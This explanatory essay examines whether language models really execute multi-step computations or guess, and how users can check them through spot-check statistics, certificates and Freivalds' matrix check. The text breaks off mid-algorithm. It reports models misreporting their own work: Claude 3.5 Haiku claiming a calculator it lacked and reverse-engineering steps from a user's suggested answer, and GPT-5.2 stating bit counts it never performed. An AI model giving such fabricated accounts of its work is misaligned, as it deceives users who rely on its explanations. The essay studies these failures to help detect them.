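Running code solves Tower of Hanoi with far less computation. The model writes a short program, and a processor carries out the million moves in about a second, with no need for voting.

Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools on purpose. They compare their test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could give the answer, because the teacher wants to assess their understanding. Excluding tools is reasonable when testing what a model can do by itself. But a test without tools does little to show whether a user should trust an answer, since a correct program gives the right moves whether or not the model understands the puzzle.

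They also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could write complex code. Lawsen's small test suggests part of an answer. A recursive program for Tower of Hanoi is only a few lines long, however many disks there are, so a model has far fewer chances to make a mistake when writing it than when listing the moves. Lawsen's test doesn't cover puzzles with less familiar solutions, for which the model would have to devise the program.

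Code also doesn't reduce the number of steps in a procedure. Tower of Hanoi with 64 disks takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves, and a processor making a billion moves per second would need 585 years to list them. Trying every possible selection from 100 parcels at the same speed would take about 40 trillion years. A better algorithm can help with some tasks of this kind, but the model has to know or find one. Otherwise it has to either admit that it can't finish or guess, as it would without a processor.

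Many tasks contain steps that no one knows how to write as a program. Sinha and colleagues point out that reasoning is often too fuzzy for a tool, and that calling the right tools in the right order also requires reliable execution. For example, if the task is to find every pair of conflicting clauses in a 200-clause contract, a program can go through all 19,900 pairs without missing any, but a language model or a lawyer has to judge each pair. Code removes the risk that the model skips pairs without reporting it, but doesn't make the individual judgements more accurate.

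Letting a model run code can make its results worse if the model uses it badly. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with definite answers. The organisers asked them to avoid questions that were difficult only because of a computation. In early runs, models that could execute code tried to find the answers by brute force. Many of these runs ended in errors or ran out of time, and the models did worse than without code. The organisers therefore switched code execution off for the first round of tests in May 2026.

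By September, the effect had reversed. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of the 100 questions with code execution and 68 without it. Both runs had web search, and without code the model often used up its tokens on repeated searches and left 16 questions unanswered. The run with code also used a higher effort setting, so the difference may not be due to code alone. Stump and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the newer models are much better at balancing code and searches with reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash was an exception. Its runs with code regularly exceeded the provider's limit on tool calls, so the organisers had to test it without code, and it left 41 questions unanswered.

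## What models answer when they are denied the steps they need

Tomlinson and colleagues tested whether models need written steps by asking GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same questions with reasoning on and off. The questions covered three tasks from their proofs: majority, triplet matching and graph reachability. Without reasoning, both models soon did no better than a coin toss. Later measurements show that other models can do more computation in a single answer than these results suggest. Tracing the computation inside smaller models helps explain why failed computations often give answers close to the right ones.

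### Reasoning on and off

Each input had 5, 11, 25, 51, 75 or 101 items, which were bits for majority, numbers for triplet matching and nodes for reachability. For each task and size, the researchers generated 250 instances whose answer was yes and 250 whose answer was no, so guessing scores 50%. The answer form had a single true-or-false field, so the model had no way to report that it hadn't finished.

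OpenAI lets developers turn GPT-5.2's reasoning off completely. Without reasoning, its accuracy dropped quickly towards 50% as the inputs grew. Even the low effort setting was enough to make it nearly perfect on all three tasks, and its reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. Google doesn't allow a budget of zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its "off" condition was the minimum of 128 reasoning tokens, and its accuracy with that budget also fell to chance.

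Long inputs alone don't explain the failures. Without reasoning, models stayed close to perfect on two control tasks: finding the largest number in a list and deciding whether two sequences are equal. With reasoning on, they used no more tokens for longer inputs than for shorter ones. According to the theory of limited information flow, deciding equality needs no chain of thought, so the models had trouble on the tasks where the theory predicts they would.

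A model that scores at chance may still have had some information about the answer. The researchers made the majority task as hard as possible by giving every list of 101 bits either 50 or 51 ones. Even a model that could estimate the number of ones fairly accurately, to within two or three, would score little better than chance.

Reasoning helped Gemini less than it helped GPT-5.2. On 101 bits, Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens of its 32,768-token limit, or roughly 80 to 90 per bit, and got only about 75% of the answers right. Small counting errors would be enough to explain the score. If one miscounted bit leaves the answer right half the time, 75% accuracy means that about half the runs contained an error, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per bit.

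The experiment provides evidence that these tasks need written steps, but little evidence about what happens near the response limit. Even Gemini's 9,000 tokens are far below that limit, and GPT-5.2 used fewer. A model that reliably uses a few thousand tokens might still stop early on a task that needs 100,000.

### Fifty, 100 and 200 words

The researchers then kept GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning off and had it write its steps in the visible answer, where they could limit the length. In one prompt they told it to think step by step. In others they asked for exactly 50, 100 or 200 words, and in another they described an algorithm to follow.

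On triplet matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words raised accuracy but did not bring it close to perfect on the longer inputs. With 200 words, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect even at 101 items. Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that the model's hidden reasoning uses more tokens than it needs.

For triplet matching, 200 words may have been enough for another reason. The model has to decide whether two numbers in the list add up to a target, with sums wrapping around at 203 when the list has 101 numbers. The researchers built the "yes" lists by planting one matching pair and filling the rest with random numbers. In such a list, each number has about a 39% chance of having a partner. A model that checks ten numbers and finds no partner for any of them can answer no and be wrong on fewer than 1% of the "yes" lists.

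Repeated numbers are an even easier clue, because the "no" lists never contain any and the longer "yes" lists almost always do. A model could therefore score nearly 100% by looking for repeats, without adding anything. GPT-5.2's failure without reasoning suggests that it did not use this clue in a single pass, and in the printed examples it did look for partners. But 200 words would be enough either to search all 101 numbers or to search only the first dozen. By the definition used here, answering "no" after checking only a dozen is a guess, and the accuracy figures can't distinguish it from a full search.

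Results on Majority were poor with visible steps. Even when the prompt told GPT-5.2 to count one bit at a time, it sometimes gave only a total and sometimes refused. In one response, it wrote "I can't provide the requested step-by-step chain-of-thought counting" and then correctly reported 13 ones and 12 zeros. Tomlinson and colleagues presume that OpenAI trained or prompted the model not to reveal its reasoning, and that the refusals are a side effect. The same model can evidently count when its hidden reasoning is on, so a model can have a method and room to carry it out but still not use it.

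### How much fits into an immediate answer

GPT-5.2 could not reliably tell 50 ones from 51 without reasoning, but other models can do much harder-looking calculations in an immediate answer. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on problems they had to answer immediately. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right after seeing ten examples that gave only questions and answers. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so the model probably hadn't memorised most of the products.

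That is a large change in a short time. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models with little or no reasoning did well on addition but very poorly on multiplication and division. Reasoning models did better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two studies used different problems and scoring methods. Still, it's no longer safe to assume that a model needs written steps to multiply four-digit numbers.

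Qwen3.5-397B got almost none of the problems right in a second test, where each problem had five to seven nested arithmetic operations. The contrast fits what theorists say about parallel and serial work, since the digit products in a multiplication don't depend on each other, while a nested expression has to be evaluated from the inside out. The theorems don't rule out success on the second test, though, because a fixed number of operations could in principle fit into a fixed number of layers.

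Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used questions that combine a few simple steps:

| Type of question | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Two facts, added | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6 = 80) | 21% | 27% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana (Chandigarh, so "h") | 61% | 69% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% | 18% |

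The percentages show how often the answer was correct without any written steps. In the last example, the model has to double 51 to get 102, subtract 21 to get 81, triple that to get 243 and subtract 79 to get 164. (The real questions also contain equations the model doesn't need.) This is easy for anyone who can write down the three intermediate numbers, but DeepSeek V3 failed more than two thirds of the time.

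### Adding tokens that mean nothing

A chain of thought records intermediate results and also gives the model more forward passes. Researchers can separate these two effects by placing filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, but it can't record intermediate results because it is the same for every question.

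Early models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without filler, according to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). Brauer and colleagues found that recent models do benefit, with filler raising DeepSeek V3's score on systems of equations from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller when the models had to add two facts, at 3 points for DeepSeek V3 and 8 for Kimi K2. Filler had no effect when it came before the question, and very long filler lowered scores again.

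To see what happens at the dots, the researchers converted the network's internal values at each layer and position into the token they most resembled. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two numbers it had memorized as facts, the first number appeared at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer, only when the model answered correctly. When it answered incorrectly, both numbers still appeared, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

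The researchers also tested whether the answer depends on what the network stores at the dots. They took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the age at which Mozart died, and copied the stored values at 100 dots from one question's run into the other's. In 13% of cases, the model then gave the answer to the question the values came from. In most of the rest, that answer rose in the model's ranking of possible tokens, typically from 96th to 11th, but didn't reach the top. So the dots carry part of the computation, though evidently not all of it.

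Filler dots don't add depth. On systems of equations, the intermediate numbers appeared at the dots in the same order of layers as they did without dots, with the early steps in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With a written chain of thought, each number appeared just before the model wrote it down, and the next step could then start again from the first layer. Dots let the network spread out a calculation that already nearly fits into its layers, perhaps by looking up two facts at different positions at once, but they offer no obvious way to follow a chain of pointers longer than the layers allow.

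Other results are less consistent. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, including Fibonacci numbers and animal names, and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. Which filler helped depended on the model, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. With Qwen3-235B, an older model in the same family, the kinds that hurt multiplication most when the prompt had no examples helped most when it had ten. No kind helped that model on nested arithmetic.

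Some of the gains from filler can't come from extra work on the question. In one experiment on multiplication without examples, the researchers blocked the filler positions from receiving any information from earlier text, and the benefit remained. They suggest that filler may also help by changing how the model distributes its attention. Filler can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to computation. When the filler was a list of animals or fruits, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from about 90% to nearly zero, because the model wrote long answers that broke the format instead of short ones.

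*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that filler tokens improved small models by up to about 12 points on multiple-choice tests of general and scientific knowledge, but larger models gained much less. Here too, it's hard to say what the extra tokens contributed, because these tests don't have a clear number of steps.

A model can do more computation than its visible text shows. Brauer and colleagues got Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, to write its own filler, either dots or counting numbers, instead of words. In the responses where it did so, its accuracy on systems of equations was 45.8% with 25 counting numbers, compared with 28.7% without filler. An answer that shows no working may therefore still come from a real calculation, as long as the calculation is short.

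### Why wrong answers come out close

When a calculation needs more steps than a model is allowed, the model still has to produce a token, and the answer is often nearly right. Asked for 1,025 modulo 57 (the remainder when 1,025 is divided by 57) and told to reply with the number only, GPT-4.1 gave 59 a probability of 53% and 58 a probability of 46%. 57 × 17 is 969, so the remainder is 56. Neither 59 nor 58 is possible, because a remainder has to be smaller than the number you divide by.

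The same test covered every number from 970 to 1,025. GPT-4.1 did better at the lower end of the range, and its top answer was usually within 3 of the correct one. For 1,018, it was split between 52 and 53, while the correct answer is 49. Anyone who knows what a remainder is can reject 59, since the remainder must be between 0 and 56, but 52 is possible and so doesn't look wrong. Random guesses in that range would have missed by much more, so GPT-4.1 seems to have had a good estimate of the size of the answer without the exact value.

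Nobody appears to have traced how GPT-4.1 does this, but researchers have traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. In a study from 2025, they broke the model's internal activity into features, patterns that respond to a recognisable property of the text, and followed how the features influence each other. For 36 + 59, they found two paths running side by side:

- One path estimated the size. It combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrived at a sum near 92.
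- The other worked out the last digit. It recognised a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and looked up that their sum ends in 5.

The model combined a rough estimate of 92 with a last digit of 5 to get 95. It did not use the school method of carrying a 1 from one column to the next. Combining an estimate with a last digit works for two-digit sums because only one candidate fits both, but for larger numbers many do.

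Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a related structure in three mid-sized models, which represent numbers as points on a helix (a curve like a spiral staircase) and seem to add two numbers by manipulating their helices. A point's height on the helix can represent the number's size, and its angle can represent the number's place in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit. The helix also plays some part in multiplication and modular arithmetic, though the evidence for addition is stronger. All of these findings come from models older or smaller than current ones, which may use other methods.

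### One multiplication, worked through

The product of 7,394 and 8,526 is 63,041,244. Suppose a model answers 63,018,644. This is off by 22,600, or less than 0.04%, and its first three and last two digits are correct.

The correct digits are the ones that take much less computation than the full multiplication. Rounding to 7,400 × 8,500 gives 62.9 million, so the answer must be about 63 million. Rounding only the first number gives 7,400 × 8,526, or 63.09 million, which suggests that the first three digits are 630. The last digit follows from 4 × 6 = 24, and the last two from 94 × 26 = 2,444.

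The three digits in between do. The next table shows the schoolbook method, column by column from the right. In each column, you add the products of single digits and the carry from the column before.

| Column | Sum of digit products | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ones | 24 | 0 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Tens | 54 + 8 = 62 | 2 | 64 | 4 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 18 + 18 + 20 = 56 | 6 | 62 | 2 | 6 |
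| Thousands | 42 + 6 + 45 + 32 = 125 | 6 | 131 | 1 | 13 |
| Ten thousands | 14 + 15 + 72 = 101 | 13 | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Hundred thousands | 35 + 24 = 59 | 11 | 70 | 0 | 7 |
| Millions | 56 | 7 | 63 | 63 | |

The thousands digit depends on ten of the 16 digit products and on three carries. If one of the four products in its own column is off by 1, the digit changes, but the number as a whole barely does. The ones digit depends on a single product. The leading digits depend in principle on all the products and carries, but an estimate usually gets them right because most of the columns further to the right contribute too little to change them.

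Knowing only that the product starts with 630 and ends with 44 leaves 1,000 candidates, one for each choice of the three missing digits. A reader who checks only the size and the last digits can't tell the correct product from the 999 wrong ones. The small transformers that Amiri and colleagues trained without a chain of thought also failed mainly on the middle digits.

An immediate answer to such a question can still have the right middle digits. Qwen3.5-397B got about nine in ten four-digit products completely right, and carries can in theory be worked out in parallel. But when a model can't get the whole product right, its training still favors getting the easier digits right, because a number with the right length, beginning and end is a better prediction than a random one. The errors are then in the middle, where a quick look is least likely to find them, though a check with remainders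 exposes this one in a few seconds.

### What models report about their own work

People who doubt an answer often ask the model how it got there. The researchers compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 with a trace of its computation. The model answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That method is valid and the model's sum was right, but the trace showed a rough estimate and a looked-up last digit instead. The researchers point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic through a separate process.

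In a more serious case from the same study, one step of a longer problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one. The cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation that could have produced such a value, which suggested that the model had guessed. The researchers caution that their method misses part of what happens inside the model, so they can't rule out a hidden calculation.

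In another version of the problem, the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the trace showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get the cosine it needed. It then presented 0.8 as the result of its calculation. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model produced steps that led to the new one. A reader checking the last step would have found it correct, because the model had derived 0.8 from the user's answer. When the model was asked for the square root of 0.64, which it can work out, its written steps matched the trace.

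GPT-5.2, a newer model than Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave reports of a similar form in the majority experiment. With its hidden reasoning off, it wrote about one list of 25 bits: "Counting the 1s gives 13. The remaining 12 are 0s." The list had 12 ones. The model did not go through the bits one at a time in its response, and with reasoning off it had no hidden text in which to do so. To get so close, it must have estimated the number in some way, perhaps within a forward pass.

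For other lists, GPT-5.2 did write out the count. In one response it recorded the running total after each of the 25 bits, and in another it listed the positions of all 12 ones, so a reader can check either record against the list. In a third response it wrote "Counted 25 bits total", which gives a reader no record of the count to check, although the prompt had asked for a count bit by bit. The total that followed happened to be right.

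## How often a spot-check lets a guess through

Someone who gets a table of 1,000 rows from a language model will rarely check more than ten or twenty of them. If they pick the rows at random, simple formulas give the chance that bad work passes and a limit on how many errors the table could still contain when the sample has none. But users often don't meet the conditions for these formulas. Even when they do, a clean sample is better evidence about the answers than about how the model got them.

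### The case for checking a sample

Industry has long relied on samples. The US military tested samples of bullets in the Second World War, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. Testing a bullet uses it up, so the military couldn't test them all, but testing none risked failures in battle. People also commonly use samples to save money and time. A standard for coated articles from ASTM, an organisation that publishes technical standards, adds that inspecting everything is tiring and boring, and therefore likely to cause errors. So a person may well find more errors by checking 20 rows carefully than by skimming 1,000.

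Suppose a share e of the rows is wrong. A row picked at random is then right with probability 1 − e, and k random rows are all right with a probability of about

(1 − e)^k

If 5% of rows are wrong and a checker looks at 20, the chance of finding no errors is about 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The formula is approximate because a checker doesn't pick the same row twice, so each correct row they draw leaves fewer correct ones. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* gives the exact chance as 35.5% for a batch of 1,000, compared with 35.8% for an infinitely large one. The next table shows how often work passes at other error rates.

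| Wrong rows | 10 checks | 20 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 20% | 11% | 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

This formula gives the same result even if the model's errors are all in one block or share a cause, because the randomness comes from the checker's choice of what to check. By contrast, p^T, the formula for a long chain of steps, requires the errors to be independent.

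The size of the whole table hardly matters either. Checking a fixed percentage of each batch gives uneven protection, though factories used to do this in the belief that the protection was constant. *Statistical Quality Control* gives an example in which 4% of the items in each batch are defective. If an inspector checks 10% of the items and rejects the batch if any are defective, 81% of 50-item batches pass, but less than 2% of 1,000-item batches do. The difference comes from the number of items checked, which is five in the small batch and 100 in the large one.

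Random checks can catch even someone who is trying to cheat. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes how a client can test whether a storage company still holds a file without downloading it. The client asks about random blocks and stores only a small, fixed amount of data to verify the replies. By the formula above, if 1% of the file is missing, checking 459 random blocks has a 99% chance of detecting the loss, however large the file is.

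### What a clean sample rules out

A checker who finds no errors usually wants to know how bad the work could still be. The standard method is to find the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − e)^k equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

Twenty checks that find no errors rule out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above 13.9%. For more than about 30 checks, this limit is close to 3/k, where k is the number of checks. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no serious injuries to blood vessels. Depending on the series, the upper limit on the true risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

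*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the same formula in reverse to plan how many patients a small trial needs. For a table, the formula gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If 1% of the rows are wrong, that takes ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) checks, which rounds up to 299. In a table of only 1,000 rows, 258 are enough because the sample is a large part of the table.

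The 95% confidence level means that if the error rate were above 14%, fewer than 5% of 20-answer samples would be clean. It does not mean that after 20 clean checks there is a 95% probability that the error rate is below 14%. That probability also depends on a prior, which states how likely each error rate was before the check. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting recommendations.

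After 20 checks that turn up no errors, a prior that treats all error rates as equally likely gives an expected error rate of 4.5%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 2.4%. In a table of 10,000 rows, those rates mean 455 and 238 expected errors. Winkler and colleagues recommend putting everything you know into the prior, which here would include the model's record on similar tables. They also caution that a deliberately pessimistic figure can backfire when someone uses it in a later calculation.

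A rule that tolerates no errors also rejects a lot of good work. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* calculates pass rates for 52 checks with up to three errors allowed. Work with 1% errors passes 99.8% of the time, and work with 10% errors passes 22% of the time. Allowing no errors would lower these rates to 59% and 0.4%. Which rule is better depends on whether rejecting good work or accepting bad work does more harm.

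### Redoing the work or asking again

The protection is stronger if the user redoes every table that fails. The user then corrects most tables with many errors, and the tables with few errors do little harm even though they usually pass. With 20 checks and no errors allowed, the average share of errors left over many tables is about e·(1 − e)²⁰, where e is the model's error rate. This average is at most 1.8%, which occurs when e is just under 5%. The limit applies only to the average, so an individual table that passes may be much worse.

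It also depends on the user correcting the failed tables. Asking the model again until a table passes takes less work, but achieves almost nothing if the model has the same error rate on every attempt. *Statistical Quality Control* gives the example of a factory where 4% of the products are defective. An inspector checks five items from each batch of 50 and rejects the batch if any of them is defective. This rejects 18.5% of batches, but 3.6% of the items in the accepted batches are still defective. The accepted batches are better only because the five checked items are known to be good, and the other 45 are as likely to be defective as before.

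If a model gets 5% of rows wrong, a user would need about three attempts, on average, to get a table that passes a spot-check of 20 rows. About 5% of the unchecked rows in that table would still be wrong. Asking again helps only if some attempts are better than others, for example because the model worked through the rows in one attempt and guessed in another.

### Checking only the part the model worked out

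In the storage test, the company can't tell in advance which blocks the client will ask about. But users who check a language model's work often start at the top, which may be the most accurate part. In Apple's Tower of Hanoi puzzles with ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake after about 100 moves. A reader who checked only the first 50 moves would usually have found nothing wrong.

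Suppose a model does the first 100 rows of a table properly and guesses the other 900, with 80% of the guesses correct. The table then has 180 wrong rows, or 18%. The chance that ten checks find none of them depends on how the user picks the rows:

| Ten rows to check | Chance that the table passes |
|---|---:|
| Random rows from the whole table | 14% |
| One random page of ten consecutive rows | 20% |
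| Five random rows from the first 100 and five from the rest | 33% |
| Random rows from the first 100 | 100% |

A random page is worse than ten random rows because one page in ten comes entirely from the part that the model did properly.

Auditors have rules against choosing only convenient items. The AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, requires that every item have a chance of selection, and an earlier version of the sampling standard from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, has a similar rule. But the formula (1 − e)^k holds only if every row has the same chance. A user who takes five rows from the first 100 and five from the rest gives every row a chance, but lets this table through more than twice as often as one who picks from the whole table. The simplest remedy is to let a random number generator choose the rows after the model has finished.

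### When one answer is almost always right

The storage company also can't guess what is in a missing block, whereas a language model can often guess a label. Suppose someone asks a model to mark each of 1,000 clauses as risky or not, and 50 of them are risky. A model that answers "no" every time, without reading the clauses, is right 95% of the time. Its work passes 10 random checks 60% of the time and 20 checks 36% of the time.

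The formula is correct in this case. The error rate is 5%, which would be acceptable to a user who could tolerate that many errors whichever labels were wrong. But the model has missed every risky clause, so the table is useless to anyone who wanted to find them. On average, only one random check in 20 lands on a risky clause, and the other 19 would give the same result whether or not the model did any work. A user needs 59 random checks for a 95% chance of including at least one risky clause.

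The number of correct checks therefore means little unless we also know the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. If there are 50 equally common labels, ten correct answers out of ten are strong evidence that the model did the work, since blind guessing would get all ten right about once in 10¹⁷ attempts. If there are only two labels and one of them is correct 95% of the time, the same result is hardly evidence at all.

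### When one error is enough

All sampling inspection is based on the premise that a few errors are acceptable, according to SQC Online, a quality-control site. *Statistical Quality Control* calls it an "illusion" that a perfect sample means a perfect batch. For some tasks, however, a single error can ruin the result. If a model has to find the cheapest of 1,000 offers and misreads that offer's price, it names the wrong supplier even if it reads the other 999 correctly. Someone who checks 20 of the prices has a 2% chance of finding the mistake. For a 95% chance, they would have to check 950.

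Even a very careful worker has this problem. At 99.9% accuracy per item, only about 37% of 1,000-item jobs are free of errors, but 98% pass a check of 20 random items. An exact count is therefore often wrong even when a spot-check finds no errors, although two errors can occasionally cancel out.

A spot-check can also miss an error in a long process with one final result. If a model makes a mistake at step 400 of 1,000, it may carry out every later step correctly from the wrong value and still get the wrong final result. Someone who recalculates random steps from the values the model wrote down finds the error only if step 400 is in the sample, because every other step is correct by itself.

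A sample is weak evidence that something is the best, as the trio of parcels shows. Suppose the user compares the model's trio with 20 picked at random from the 161,700 possible trios and finds none closer to 50 kilograms. At 95% confidence, up to 14% of all trios, or about 22,500, could still be closer. After 299 comparisons with the same result, about 1,600 could still be closer. A model that picked a fairly good trio and stopped would probably pass.

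### Checks that wrong answers pass

The formulas also assume that the checker recognises every error in the sample, but real checks often miss some. A reader may check only whether a number has a reasonable size, a date has the right format or a summary sounds like the original. Language models' guesses tend to pass these checks, as with the multiplication that was wrong only in its middle digits.

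If a check exposes only a share s of the wrong rows, the chance that the work passes becomes

(1 − e·s)^k

If 5% of rows are wrong and a checker examines 20, the work passes 36% of the time if the checker catches every error in those rows, but 60% of the time if they catch only half. At 95% confidence, 20 clean checks then rule out only error rates above 28%, twice the earlier figure. If the checker catches one error in ten, 20 clean checks can't rule out any error rate at that confidence, because even a table with every row wrong would pass 12% of the time.

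More checks can't fully make up for this. In its auditing standards, PCAOB uses the term "nonsampling risk" for the danger that an auditor chooses an unsuitable procedure or fails to recognise an error, which can make a procedure ineffective even if the auditor examines every item. It gives the example of confirming the debts in a company's books with the customers who owe them, which can't be relied on to reveal debts that the company never recorded. Similarly, checking every risky clause that a model has found doesn't reveal the ones it missed.

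Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such studies, advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, how many patients they observed, and for how long. Similarly, a user can test a spot-check by applying it to a few answers they already know are wrong.

### What a pass reveals about the method

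Even a random sample with a perfect check may reveal little about whether the model did the work. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose faithful execution gets every row right, while guessing gets each row right with probability g. Work from faithful execution then always passes k checks, and guessed work passes with probability g^k. The odds of faithful execution after a pass are

odds before × 1/g^k

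If faithful execution and guessing were equally likely at the start and g is 95%, 20 correct answers out of 20 raise the odds of faithful execution to 1/0.358, or 2.8 to 1, which is a probability of 74%. There is still about a one in four chance that the model guessed. The next table gives the probability of faithful execution for other cases, again starting from even odds.

| Accuracy of guesses | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
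|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 90% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 63% | 74% | 93% | 99% |
| 99% | 53% | 55% | 62% | 73% |

The more often a model's guesses are correct, the less evidence a passed spot-check gives that the model did the computation. If a model recalls every answer correctly from memory, g is 100%, and a pass gives no such evidence.

Even odds are also generous for a large task. If a user thinks there is only a 10% chance that the model did the work, 20 passes raise this to just 24%. The response's token count can help set the starting odds. If the response is far too short for the task, the model ran no code, and there is no known shortcut, then even before any checks the model is very unlikely to have done the work, so a perfect sample mainly shows that its guesses are good.

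A real model may also work through every row and still get 1% of them wrong. Such work passes a check of 20 rows only 82% of the time, which lowers the probability that the model did the work, given a pass, from 74% to 70%. More importantly, a failed check no longer proves that the model guessed. If the user finds one or more errors in the 20 rows, there is still a 22% chance that the model did the work and slipped. The number of errors helps the user tell the two apart, since five errors in 20 are far more typical of guessing than of slips.

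### Accurate enough, or actually done

A user may want to know whether the output is accurate enough, or whether the model carried out the procedure. A random spot-check with a reliable test can establish accuracy without showing whether the model carried out the procedure. Often only accuracy matters. Suppose a photo agency has a model tag 100,000 pictures for a search engine. Each tag is used separately, an occasional wrong one does little damage, and the agency can measure the accuracy with a few hundred random checks. If 97% of the tags are right, the agency doesn't need to know how the model chose them.

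How the model reaches its answers starts to matter when someone wants to rely on it for work they haven't sampled. A model that marks every clause as safe is 95% accurate on contracts where 5% of clauses are risky, but only 70% accurate where 30% are. Similarly, in industrial quality control, NIST describes acceptance sampling as a way to decide about one batch, and recommends control charts, which track measurements over time, for judging the process that makes the batches. But a control chart for a language model would track only its answers, so it might show that accuracy had dropped without showing whether the model had ever done the work.

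The method also matters when someone has promised that the work was complete. Suppose a law firm tells a client that it has compared all 19,900 pairs of clauses in a 200-clause contract, and that 199 of the pairs conflict. If the firm's model compared only a tenth of the pairs and answered "no conflict" for the rest, it would miss about 179 of the conflicts. Its error rate would be 0.9%, and 20 random checks would find no errors 83% of the time.

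## Checks that cost less than the task and still catch guesses

Someone who samples 20 pairs of clauses leaves the other 19,880 unchecked, but some tasks have a quick check that tests the whole result at once. One is matrix multiplication, a task of n³ steps that can be checked in far fewer. Sikka and Sikka use it as an example, but they hold that checking a task of n³ steps takes at least n³ steps.

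### Answers that come with evidence

If you look for a divisor of 8,051 by trying the primes in order, the first one that works is 83, the 23rd prime. If a model gives the answer 83 × 97, you can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference in work grows with the size of the number. Nobody knows how to factor every 1,000-digit number on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, but the same computer can multiply two claimed factors in a fraction of a second. The factors are a certificate, which is extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer with less work than it takes to find it.

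Satisfiability problems also have certificates. The task is to set true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list holds. For example, "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C" all hold when A and C are true and B is false. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible settings, but checking a proposed one takes a single pass through the list.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The definition doesn't require certificates for "no" answers. If a model reports that no setting satisfies all the conditions, no known type of short certificate would confirm this in every case.

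In the grammar test RELIC, too, checking an answer can take much less computation than finding it. To prove that a grammar generates a string of 50 symbols, a model can list the 99 rule applications that produce it, of which 49 replace one symbol with two and 50 produce the final symbols. A program can check these steps almost instantly, whereas the standard procedure for finding them takes millions of operations on a large grammar. A user who asks for the steps and checks them will therefore catch every false "yes". There is no equally simple proof for a "no", so a model could still guess when it gives that answer.

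Claims that something is the best are harder to certify, with some exceptions. Suppose a model has to pick the three parcels whose total weight is closest to 50 kilograms. If its three weigh exactly 50, two additions are enough to prove that no trio comes closer. If they weigh 49.9, the checker still has to rule out every trio that might be closer. A lower bound can sometimes prove that a round trip through a set of cities is the shortest. Every round trip uses two roads at each city, so its length is at least half the sum of the two shortest roads at every city. A trip of exactly that length must be the shortest. Most shortest trips are longer than this bound, though, and nobody knows a short proof that works for all of them.

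We can't tell from a certificate how the model found the answer. The model may have recalled 83 × 97 or made a lucky guess, but the factors are correct either way.

### Testing a matrix product with random numbers

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast check for matrix products in 1977. Suppose a model claims that the product of two n×n matrices A and B is C. One round of the check works as follows:

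1. Draw a list r of n random numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, which gives a new list of n numbers, and then multiply A by that list.
3. Multiply C by r.
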